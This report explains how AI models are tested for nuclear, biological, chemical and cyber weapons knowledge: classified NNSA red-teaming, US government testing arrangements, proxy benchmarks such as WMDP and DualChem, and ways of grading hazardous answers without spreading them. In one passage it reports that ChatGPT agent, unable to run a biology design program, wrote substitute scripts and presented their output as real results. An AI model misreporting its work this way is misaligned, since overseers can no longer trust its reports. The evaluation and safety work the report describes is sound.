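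The result of NNSA's red-teaming would do the most to settle the dispute. Khlaaf is mostly right about current models if a year of expert probing got nothing from Claude beyond textbook physics, and wrong if it got more. NNSA presumably knows which, but publishing either answer would carry a risk. If it said that Claude had produced accurate weapon information, adversaries would learn where to look. If it routinely announced that it had found nothing, they could infer from the first missing announcement that it had found something.

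Commercial interest is another reason to want independent evidence. Axios reported in 2024 that AI companies were competing for government contracts, and that Anthropic had just arranged to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies through Amazon and the software company Palantir. An agency can honestly test a product that other parts of the government are buying, but outsiders would find its verdict easier to accept if someone with no stake in the sale could check it.

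### Who tests what in the US government

The pilot began six months before there was a general policy for such tests. On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that set one and divided the testing by subject and level of secrecy. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the text under the title *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024).

| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing | Deadlines for classified work |
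|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Commerce Department | National Security Agency (NSA) | Capability within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, through NNSA | Energy Department, through NNSA | Capability within 120 days, first evaluations within 180 |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce Department | Still to be planned | Roadmap within 210 days, pilot project within 270 |

All of this testing was voluntary for the companies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), handled the department's part. The government would also use the institute to tell developers about dangerous results. Other agencies had to send the institute their findings within 30 days of finishing a test, as far as classification rules allowed. A nuclear finding could therefore lose detail both when NNSA reported it to Commerce and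 when Commerce reported it to the company.

NNSA received the most detailed instructions. It was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data, with automated questions and an interface for human red-teamers. It was to test each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out more of its ability. It also needed the technical and legal means to move companies' models into these facilities quickly and safely. Each year the Energy Department would send the president a summary of its findings, any recommended corrections and a statement on whether the testing methods were good enough. That statement would have been the most useful part for outsiders, but the memorandum did not require anyone to publish it.

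According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), the department would also coordinate work across government to assess chemical, biological and other threats. Its 17 national laboratories gave it staff and secure buildings that Commerce did not have.

Classified testing for biology and chemistry came last because nobody had settled how to do it. The departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute were to draw up a roadmap covering the scope, scale and priority of classified evaluations. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists the roadmap's other items, including safeguards for sensitive information and ways to sustain the testing. The roadmap was due to the president's national security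 adviser in May 2025, with no requirement to make it public. The public record does not show whether it was finished.

All these deadlines fell after President Trump took office. On 5 June 2026 he rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he did so because the old document was outdated and had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

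The public text of the new memorandum is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence use. It omits the earlier instruction for NNSA to test models for nuclear risk, the 30-day target for doing so, and the plan for classified biological and chemical evaluations. It does require the defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days. Agencies must also form partnerships with willing companies, and these may include joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff. Some of the old programme may survive in the classified annex promised within 90 days, or simply because agencies keep doing the work. NNSA's work with Anthropic began without a presidential instruction and could continue without one.

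### Agreements with the developers

CAISI does its testing under agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These replaced earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new agreements do not depend on the 2024 memorandum, so its repeal a month later did not end them.

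The agreements let government staff test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which deals with the problem of models refusing to answer. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convened. This lets CAISI, which has no weapons programme of its own, draw on weapons experts from elsewhere in government.

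NIST says the agreements "support testing in classified environments", but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there. The official statement is safer to rely on, and it establishes only that the companies have agreed to terms that allow such testing.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The total appears to include tests done both before and after release. It is a substantial number for voluntary testing, but it is little evidence of how much anyone learned. NIST did not say how many evaluations used classified material, how many concerned weapons, or whether any developer changed or delayed a model as a result.

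The UK's AI Security Institute works closely with CAISI, its American counterpart. Both tested Claude Opus 4.5 before its release for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities, weak safeguards and misaligned behaviour. Among other things, CAISI tested whether the model could suggest accurate biological protocols and ideas for novel threats. Anthropic promised both institutes a copy of its capabilities report with few redactions, which gives them more information than the public gets.

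In July 2024, OpenAI also announced a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory, to study how well its models help people with standard biology lab tasks. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, but this study used ordinary biology tasks as a stand-in for more dangerous work.

The government's role grew again in the summer of 2026, when an executive order set up a voluntary testing programme for the most capable models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA was taking a key role in the programme and that its deputy director would not name the participating companies. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised the programme's rules in August but still had not published them in September.

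### Few testers, old models and missing tools

A good classified test needs someone who knows weapons, holds the right clearance and can get a language model to perform at its best, and few people meet all three requirements. The 2024 memorandum refers to a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government" and suggests faster clearances as one remedy. Its replacement calls for a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies could bring in, but those experts would still face the clearance waits described earlier. Until they can start, an agency may have only one or two people able to grade a given reply, too few to learn much about how often qualified graders disagree.

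Companies release new models faster than these arrangements can test them. NNSA was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the public already had it, and by the time the pilot was due to end in February 2025, the model had been available for eight months. To address this, the 2024 memorandum gave NNSA at most 30 days for each initial evaluation, but the 30 days started only when NNSA received the model at the right classification level. If a company and the government took two months to agree terms and move the model into a secure facility, the result could take three months. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, only about two months after NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet, so a report on the older model could easily have appeared after its successor.

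Old test results are still useful when they show a danger. If NNSA found that a 2024 model could already give serious help, newer and stronger models very probably can too, unless the developer has removed the knowledge. A clean result gives no assurance about the next model, though it is the kind a company would most like to cite.

Testing in a secure room also limits the tools and help that testers can use. For its own knowledge tests on Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave the model search and research tools. For longer tasks it added specialist software, and its engineers studied the model's failures and rewrote their prompts. It then reported the highest score from any version. A top-secret network has no link to the open internet, so NNSA's testers would have had to do without web search or build a substitute. They also couldn't show a failed conversation to an uncleared Anthropic engineer, since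 it might contain the secret. A classified test can therefore use better questions than a public one and still underestimate what the model can do for someone with internet access.

One remedy would be for the company to send a few cleared engineers into the facility to improve the prompts, see the failures and judge the quality of the grading. This would not help the rest of the company much, because the engineers could not tell their colleagues what they had seen.

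### What a developer can do with a summary

Suppose NNSA tells a company that its new model raises moderate concern, up from low for the previous one. The model may have become generally better at physics, or better at finding and combining published sources, or it may have learned from a particular document that should never have been in the training data. Removing that document would address the third cause but not the first. The company can't identify the cause from a high-level metric, so it will tend to choose a broad safeguard that works whatever the cause, such as a classifier. That may be part of why the NNSA partnership produced one.

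Unclassified government testing can be far more useful to engineers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the two institutes internal documents, live classifier scores, and several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected. The teams were in touch daily during critical phases. The testers explained how they had got past the safeguards, and after one finding Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

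Besides secrecy, the difference comes from what the testers were looking for. The institutes were looking for weaknesses in a filter, which a company can fix once someone demonstrates them. NNSA was looking for dangerous knowledge, and it could not show the company a correct answer without disclosing it. More goodwill between the agency and the company would not remove that obstacle, but a finer scale might help. For instance, NNSA could report separate levels of concern for broad stages of a weapons project, if its classification officers agreed that the breakdown would not reveal classified information.

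Voluntary testing also depends on the government and the company staying on good terms. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It allows waivers of up to a year, which can cover "test and evaluation arrangements". The drafters evidently saw that a procurement dispute could also cut off testing.

### Tests that look like weapons work

The items for the biological and chemical roadmap included safeguards to ensure that evaluations were "not misconstrued as offensive capability development". A thorough test can sound like a weapons programme, because government scientists in a secret facility ask a powerful AI to design a pathogen, have experts judge whether the design would work, and then adjust the model to see if it can do better.

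International law makes this more serious for biology and chemistry than for nuclear weapons. The United States openly has a nuclear arsenal, so another country learns little from hearing that NNSA employees discuss bomb design with an AI model. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban all development of the weapons they cover but permit protective work. The difference between the two is often their purpose, which a foreign government cannot determine from outside a classified building. The biological treaty also has no inspectors who could check.

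The concern is partly about substance as well as appearances, because a successful test leaves behind a written record of a dangerous design, an expert's grade confirming that it is sound, and perhaps a model trained to produce more like it. A state with bad intentions would want all three. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using harmless organisms, stopping short of complete designs or destroying the replies after grading, but each step makes the test less like the task they want to measure.

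Governments could reassure each other by publishing the purpose and limits of their tests, or by inviting allied observers. The 2024 memorandum left these questions to the roadmap, and the public text that replaced it does not mention them. Cyber testing is similarly ambiguous, because the NSA evaluates how well models can attack computers and also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence. If a model finds new ways into such networks, the agency's evaluators would treat that as a warning, but their colleagues might also find the model useful.

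## Proxy tests built from material that can be shared

A classified test lets experts ask the questions that matter most, but few people outside the facility learn much from the result. A proxy test instead asks only about material that can be shared, and evaluators treat the score as a sign of what the model knows about the material left out. Anyone who has the questions and answers can run the test on a new model within hours, without a clearance or a secure room.

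To build a proxy test, researchers pick knowledge close to the dangerous kind, screen out whatever is restricted or too hazardous, and have experts write and check the questions. They then draw a conclusion from the score. At each step, they lose some information about the danger they want to measure.

### How WMDP's authors chose and screened their questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) documents in detail the steps used to build one such test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The paper describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. OpenAI later counted 3,668 in the published set. The team came from 21 organisations, including the Center for AI Safety; Scale AI, which makes training data and tests for AI; and the biosecurity group SecureBio. They made the test public because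 developers kept most of their own evaluations private, which held back outside research on reducing the risk.

The team began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would go through. For each stage, they looked for knowledge that was a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous kind. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a student could open a particular safe but isn't allowed to ask about it. The examiner could ask how locks work in general (a precursor), how to open a simpler safe (a neighbour) or how to use one of the tools (a component). A student who fails all of these probably can't open the safe, but one who passes may still lack a detail specific to that safe, which the examiner can't test.

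Proxy tests omit some topics altogether. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a public test cannot list every relevant area of biology. They covered the release of a biological agent mainly with questions about historical attacks, and included none about releasing pandemic pathogens.

Next, experts in each field flagged questions that seemed sensitive, and the team removed them immediately. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged every question in those fields. Outside lawyers then helped the team check the set against US export controls, including ITAR and the EAR. The questions that fail such a screen are often the ones that would reveal most about dangerous ability. The experts also judged risk by their own standards, which may differ, and a reviewer without a clearance cannot reliably catch a classified fact. Checking questions one at a time can miss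 what the whole collection reveals, although the team consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas of biology to cover.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Each four-option question needed one answer that competent experts would accept and three plausible wrong ones. This format is better for testing facts in the literature than the judgement a scientist uses when an experiment fails and there are several possible explanations.

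Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The low score is therefore more informative, but leading models stopped getting low scores on the biology questions some time ago. To interpret a high score, an evaluator needs information that multiple-choice answers don't provide. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists who the attacker is, what that person could already do, and which bottleneck the model removes.

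The team also checked their proxy against a private test of 122 biology questions that they had removed during screening as too sensitive. Two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. The team then applied "unlearning", a technique for removing knowledge from a trained model. Zephyr's score on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their scores on the private questions fell to a similar level.

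This is good evidence that the public questions track somewhat more dangerous ones. However, both sets came from the same project and share a format and threat models, so similar scores are not surprising. The comparison covers only biology and two models, and a score near 65% on 122 questions has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The comparison also cannot show whether the public questions track knowledge that the authors never had.

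Unlearning also makes low scores harder to trust. For biology, the team trained the models to forget papers they had used to write the test questions. A developer who did the same could get a low score from a model that had forgotten those papers but still knew much of the wider subject. In this experiment, Zephyr also lost introductory virology, which makes its low score more believable but makes the model less useful to students.

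### One specialist's nuclear questions

A proxy for nuclear weapons knowledge has to stay further from the real subject because much of the design information is secret by law. OpenAI has built one, and its published comparisons go back to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The GPT-4.5 system card, from early 2025, describes two sets of multiple-choice questions. The larger has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to preventing the spread of weapons. The 87 questions in the smaller set cover nine topics and require expert or tacit knowledge, connections between fields or extra calculation. OpenAI describes the material in this smaller set as unclassified but potentially sensitive.

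Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT's Laboratory for Nuclear Security and Policy, wrote the questions for both sets. The card names no other author or reviewer. A single author can keep the difficulty consistent, but the test will omit any topic he considers minor or prefers to avoid, and nobody else is well placed to notice. Nuclear secrets would be missing whoever wrote the test, because authors can't write questions about the secrets they know or tell that the others are missing.

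Both sets are small, particularly the second. If its 87 questions are spread evenly across topics, each topic has fewer than ten, and one more correct answer raises the topic's score by about 10 points. GPT-4.5's 9-point gain over GPT-4o on this set, which OpenAI called significant, amounts to about eight more correct answers.

OpenAI's deep research model, which can browse the web, scored highest, with 77% on the general questions and 74% on the expert ones. OpenAI still concluded that neither deep research nor GPT-4.5 could meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. The scores alone do not support that conclusion, because the GPT-4.5 card gives no human score for comparison and no level at which a result would count as a warning. OpenAI's argument from the physical obstacles to building a nuclear weapon is better, but it would hold at almost any score, and it is weaker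 for radiological weapons, which need no fissile material.

The company wrote that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data in this work, "which limits our ability to assess certain steps" in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Energy Department. OpenAI made the same statement in its system card for deep research.

OpenAI's more recent system cards have no separate nuclear section. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates models on cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement capabilities. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) divides its capability results the same way, in line with the company's policy of not tracking nuclear capabilities. OpenAI may still run the nuclear questions privately or report them under another heading. The new layout does not remove the limit the company described in 2025.

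### What virologists score

The Virology Capabilities Test has better source material because biologists publish most of their methods. It covers laboratory techniques and troubleshooting failed experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only part.

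Developers compare their models' scores with expert averages like this one. Anthropic, for example, set the expert average as its threshold on virology questions with images, and Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice that.

However, the experts who got about a fifth of the questions right presumably do competent laboratory work, so that work doesn't require a score twice as high. They probably scored low because each question draws on a specialty that most virologists know little about and would ask a colleague to explain. A model that knows many of these specialties can offer help that a single expert cannot, though an attacker might need only one or two of them.

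The human score also depends on the set of questions. OpenAI has used a separate set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, in which the model picks one option. Humans averaged 40% on that set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that every model it compared beat that average, including the older GPT-4o. A claim that a model "outperforms virologists" is hard to interpret without knowing which questions it answered and in what form.

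SecureBio has applied the same method to more dangerous material. Its unpublished Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. Beam scored 61%, against an expert baseline of 31%, and was also among the best performers on the milder, text-only virology questions. One model is too few to establish a pattern, but if models that did well on the milder test generally did well on the more sensitive one, evaluators could rely more on the milder test.

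### Chemistry questions with two possible uses

DualChem, which Scale AI released on 28 October 2026, consists of questions that could come from a graduate student or from someone planning harm, and the wording does not reveal which. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on laboratory chemistry, from molecular design to purification and managing information. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked each one before Scale included it.

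Scale built the test under a research agreement signed in February 2025 with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), and government experts advised on the test's scope and question categories.

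Officials with restricted knowledge could improve a test without disclosing any of that knowledge. They can recommend more questions on one area and fewer on another without giving a reason. But then neither the company nor anyone who reads the scores can tell whether a topic is missing because it is unimportant or because it is too sensitive.

Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50%. The best scored about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without AI and about 48% with it.

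The people with AI did slightly worse than the average model and much worse than the best one. They may have had a weaker model, failed to ask for the right thing, or rejected correct answers. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, across eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. It also found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them.

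That study reports that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate. This figure is hard to compare with the chemistry result, because it is a ratio and the chemistry result is a difference in percentage points. The same gain in points can look much larger as a ratio when the starting score is very low. For example, a 16-point gain is a ratio of 1.5 if scores rise from 32% to 48%, but 4.2 if they rise from 5% to 21%.

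Scale also examined whether models recognised the risk in a question. They often did, but they answered most of those questions anyway, so refusals probably did not hide much of what they knew when accuracy was measured. Sehwag told FedScoop that she would have expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but the models showed no such pattern. They also agreed only weakly with experts about how serious a given case was.

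### Choosing an option, writing an answer, doing the task

The same model can look expert or mediocre depending on the test's format. The table gives OpenAI's early 2025 results for GPT-4.5 on five biology tests. One of these, BioLP-Bench, has 800 questions about laboratory procedures. For another, ProtocolQA, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions about common published procedures and removed the options. The model has to work out from a failed result what was wrong with the instructions.

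| Test | Format | GPT-4.5 | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Multiple choice | 85% | None given |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 72% | 80% (expert consensus) |
| SecureBio virology, 350 questions | Multiple choice | 56% | 40% (average) |
| BioLP-Bench | Short answer | 29% | 38.4% (experts) |
| ProtocolQA | Open answer | 18% | 42% (median expert) |

The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so format does not explain the whole spread. But OpenAI says that removing the multiple-choice options, which an attacker would not have, made ProtocolQA harder and more realistic.

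Guessing accounts for part of the advantage of multiple choice. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

Zephyr scored 42.9% on WMDP's cyber questions before unlearning, and the formula estimates that it could answer about 24% without guessing. The correction is much smaller for strong models, lowering a score of 85% to 80%. Models also rule out some wrong options before guessing, so the formula probably still overestimates their knowledge.

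Evaluators can make lucky guesses less likely by letting more than one option be correct. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, lists a "multi-select" virology test. If a model had to judge all five statements in a question correctly, a blind guess would succeed one time in 32, compared with one in five if it had to pick the single correct option.

*SciHazard* (2026) criticises WMDP and similar tests for measuring factual recall when the concern is whether a model can help someone act. Questions that require longer answers come closer to measuring this. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous agents in national security work, wrote such questions for five stages of a biological threat. A version of GPT-4.5 without safeguards scored from 0% to 59%, depending on the stage. The average of about 26% doesn't show the zero,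 which matters because an attacker has to get through every stage. The version with safeguards refused to answer and scored 0% at every stage. However, someone has to grade long answers, and the answers may themselves be hazardous to store.

In a practical task, the model has to do something, such as write working code or break into a practice system, which can reveal skills and deception that a multiple-choice test would miss. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent several such tasks in 2025. The agent scored almost perfectly at writing code for a common DNA assembly technique. On another task, it could not get a biological design program to run, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results.

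Practical tasks can mislead too. Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model searches for a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI points out that a weakness is known to exist and the model gets a hint about where to start, neither of which is typical of a real attack. The solutions to public challenges are also public. When OpenAI's deep research could browse the web, it solved 56.8% of university-level challenges, but the figure fell to 39% after OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or answers online. In biology and chemistry, tasks completed on a computer also don't test the laboratory work that would follow.

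### Tests that no longer separate models

A test is saturated when models of different ability all get nearly the same score. WMDP's biology questions were saturated by early 2025, when o1 and o3-mini scored 86%, GPT-4.5 scored 85% and deep research scored 90% with web access. Browsing added only 3 points to deep research's score, so looking up answers does not explain why it was high. OpenAI also considers the test contaminated, because anyone can publish discussions of its questions and models may learn from them. It could not rule out that the models had been trained on the questions.

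A test may stop being useful at a score well below 100%. On the 350 virology questions, deep research reached 62% in early 2025, and in July ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. On OpenAI's general nuclear questions, every model in the deep research system card except GPT-4o scored about the same. DualChem still separates models, since the best one scores about 17 points above the average.

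An average can hide progress on the hardest questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report from August, used item response theory to look for it. This method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

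Two models with abilities of 4 and 5 have a 98% and 99% chance of correctly answering an easy question with a difficulty of 0, so even hundreds of such questions would barely distinguish them. On a question with a difficulty of 4.5, their chances are 38% and 62%. A test made up mostly of easy questions will therefore give the two models almost equal averages, even though one is much better at the hard ones.

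Ellison and colleagues found that many dual-use biology tasks are no longer informative, but some harder ones still are. Recent models had made most of their gains on difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. A developer who saw only a flat average could conclude that biological capability had levelled off when it was still rising on those difficult tasks.

SecureBio's evaluation of ChatGPT agent shows how to look for gains over an earlier model with few questions. SecureBio chose 15 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that the earlier model, o3, usually failed, and 10 easier ones as controls. Like o3, ChatGPT agent answered the controls and failed the hard questions. But on ten questions from another test that required a thorough literature search, it got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5. The virology questions did not detect this improvement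 in finding information. With only ten questions, though, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

Company decisions also rely less on the easier tests now. OpenAI treats all its GPT-5.6 models as having "high" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Once a developer assumes a model is at this level, another high score on basic knowledge doesn't change the model's classification. The GPT-6.2 card has a separate section on tests for "critical" biological capability, the next level up. The GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum has no heading for WMDP, but lists open-answer questions and tasks such as predicting how a protein will function.

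Harder tests are more difficult to share. A question that challenges a 2026 model usually requires rarer knowledge than one that challenged a 2024 model, and rare knowledge in these fields is more likely to be hazardous or restricted. Publishing the questions would also let the next models learn them. Scale AI, which helped make WMDP public in 2024, is withholding DualChem's data.

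## Grading answers without spreading them

Scale AI can keep DualChem's questions on its own computers, but each time a model answers them, a person or program has to grade the answers. For an open-ended question about a dangerous procedure, the scoring guide is close to a correct set of instructions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, under which developers would publish at least one sample question and answer, with the sensitive parts blacked out if necessary. In the paper's invented example, the blacked-out passages of the answer run to about 1,050 words. A reader can tell that such an answer is long and detailed, but not whether its high mark was justified.

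Each correct reply is a new hazardous document, whatever its legal status. An evaluator who asks a model 100 questions ten times each, to average out random variation, has 1,000 replies to store, and the best may be clearer than the answer key.

A grader who lacks the right answer may reward a fluent mistake. In a harmless example, a model asked which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics might answer Chicago and add that the International Olympic Committee chose the city in 1901. The committee did choose Chicago, but the Games later moved to St. Louis. A grader without the answer key could confirm the detail about 1901 and mark the whole reply correct.

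Automatic marking can have the same flaw. Gupta and colleagues assess a model's instructions partly by comparing their wording with a set of technical and instructional markers. This detects whether a reply reads like technical instructions, but a reply with two steps in the wrong order would read much the same. McCaslin and colleagues note that some test designers found open-ended questions easier for models than questions with several correct options, possibly because good writing made up for limited knowledge.

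### A few trusted experts

The simplest arrangement is to let a few trusted or cleared experts read the questions, the scoring guide and the replies. The developer gets the experts' marks, and the public gets a summary at most. Experts can also recognise correct answers that are missing from the guide, which matters because rigid guides can lower a capable model's score.

With so few graders, one person's error or bias can move the result. McCaslin and colleagues cite a study in which information security experts agreed especially poorly when only a few took part. Under their standard, developers should report the number of graders, the graders' qualifications, how they were recruited and a statistic for their agreement, but leave out anything likely to identify an individual. If a panel has only two cleared specialists in a small field, their number and qualifications might be enough to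 identify them.

How graders settle disagreements also affects the score. A majority vote can override a justified objection, while a single senior adjudicator can have too much influence. When Anthropic's three chemistry experts split two to one over Mythos 5.1, a majority vote would have removed the dissenter's 0 from the result. That would be a mistake if the dissenter knew the procedure best, and no one can check that without access to the replies.

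### AI graders with a restricted guide

An AI grader can mark replies using the scoring guide, so fewer people have to read the guide or the replies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes using one for long-answer questions on biological threats that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific. The grader was a version of OpenAI's o1-preview model from before the company added safety measures, which might have made it refuse to discuss the material. One trusted biosecurity expert checked the grader's marks, and OpenAI adjusted both the guide and the grader in response.

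The guide and the replies stayed with the developer, and few people had to read them in bulk. But if the expert was wrong about one step, the grader could repeat the mistake each time it marked a reply. The card describes the comparison with the expert but gives no agreement rate.

The available rates come from harmless subjects. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) compared how Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and human experts marked plans for analysing health data. In *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), OpenAI's o3 matched items in AI-written templates for medical consultations to items in experts' templates, and three clinicians reviewed its work. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) compared several models' grading with that of the teaching assistants on a bioinformatics course.

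| What the graders marked | Agreement between people | Agreement between AI and people |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for analysing health data | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Medical consultation templates | 86.9% | 91% to 98%, depending on the reviewer |
| Bioinformatics assignments | — | 85% to 90% on average |
| OpenAI's biological threat questions | — | One expert checked, no rate given |

In the two medical studies, the AI grader agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with each other. Both figures probably overstate how reliable the grader is. The health study dropped 7 of its 33 scoring items to make the grader more reliable, which leaves part of each plan ungraded. In the consultation study, the clinicians judged matches that o3 had already made, and approving an existing answer is easier than reaching the same one independently.

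The clinicians' 86.9% agreement is harder to interpret once it is corrected for chance. One common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, gives 0.612, while another, Gwet's AC1, gives 0.904. They estimate chance agreement differently and diverge most when nearly all the marks fall into one category. A developer could therefore make the same panel look mediocre or excellent by choosing which one to publish.

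The bioinformatics result is the most worrying for weapons tests because most of the models graded difficult questions significantly more generously than the teaching assistants did. Useful weapons tests now consist largely of difficult questions, so a grader with the same bias would overstate the danger. The pattern may not carry over, though, since most models showed no consistent bias on the course's open-ended questions.

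*Skewed Score* (2025) points out that an agreement rate does not reveal this kind of bias. Suppose an AI grader disagrees with an expert on 10 of 100 replies, each marked pass or fail, so its agreement rate is 90%. If it is too generous on five and too harsh on five, the average is correct, but if it is too generous on all ten, the score is 10 points too high.

AI graders also tend to favour answers from their own model or its close relatives. OpenAI's card compares the company's models with three Chinese ones on questions graded by an OpenAI model. Favouritism would have made OpenAI's models look more dangerous than the Chinese ones, and the company had no commercial reason to want that.

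### A third party that returns only scores

A test owner can also give the questions and answer key to an outside organisation, which grades the replies and tells the developer only the score. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a strict version, in which a third party receives both the model and the test and runs them on its own computers. Both owners must then trust the third party, one with the model's weights and the other with the test questions.

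Developers of leading models rarely accept those terms. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form to keep a test secret. Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers instead. The answer key never leaves the third party, but the questions arrive as plain text, and the model generates any correct reply on the developer's machines. Developers can promise, even by contract, not to keep logs, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) concludes that current methods do too little to protect evaluators' secrets in particular.

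McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer omit hazardous details from its public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. This gives readers a second opinion on the hidden material, but they have to trust that body's assessment of the test's quality because they can't judge the material themselves.

Even when a test is secret, a developer can choose which score to publish. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the best result. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) names the company as Meta. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer would be tempted to publish the lowest score.

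### NIST's platform for withheld data

NIST's July road map (2026) describes a government version of third-party custody, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit their models. NIST runs the tests as a neutral party and publishes each eligible model's scores with measures of uncertainty. This leaves developers less room to pick the results they like, although taking part is voluntary.

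AITE started with three tests and results from a single model. The tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none measures knowledge of weapons. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but its timetable depends on its capacity and on how many organisations join. NIST warns in its *FAQs* not to expect results on the current tasks to carry over to new ones.

The FAQs say data and models will be protected as controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is not classified but has limits on sharing. The road map lists enough security for such data as one of its aims for the finished programme. Even then, the platform could not hold an answer key containing classified information or Restricted Data. A hazardous but unclassified biology test might qualify if its owner agreed to let NIST hold it and publish the scores.

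### Hashmarks

Bricman proposed in 2023 to do without a custodian, using a technique from password storage. A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. The hash is a string of characters calculated from the password by a one-way function, which nobody can run backwards to recover the password. When the user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the two strings.

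A "hashmark" treats test answers in the same way. For the Olympics question, it would show the question in plain text beside the hash of "St. Louis". A developer asks a model the question, hashes the reply and checks whether the two hashes match. If the model says "Chicago", the developer learns only that Chicago is wrong.

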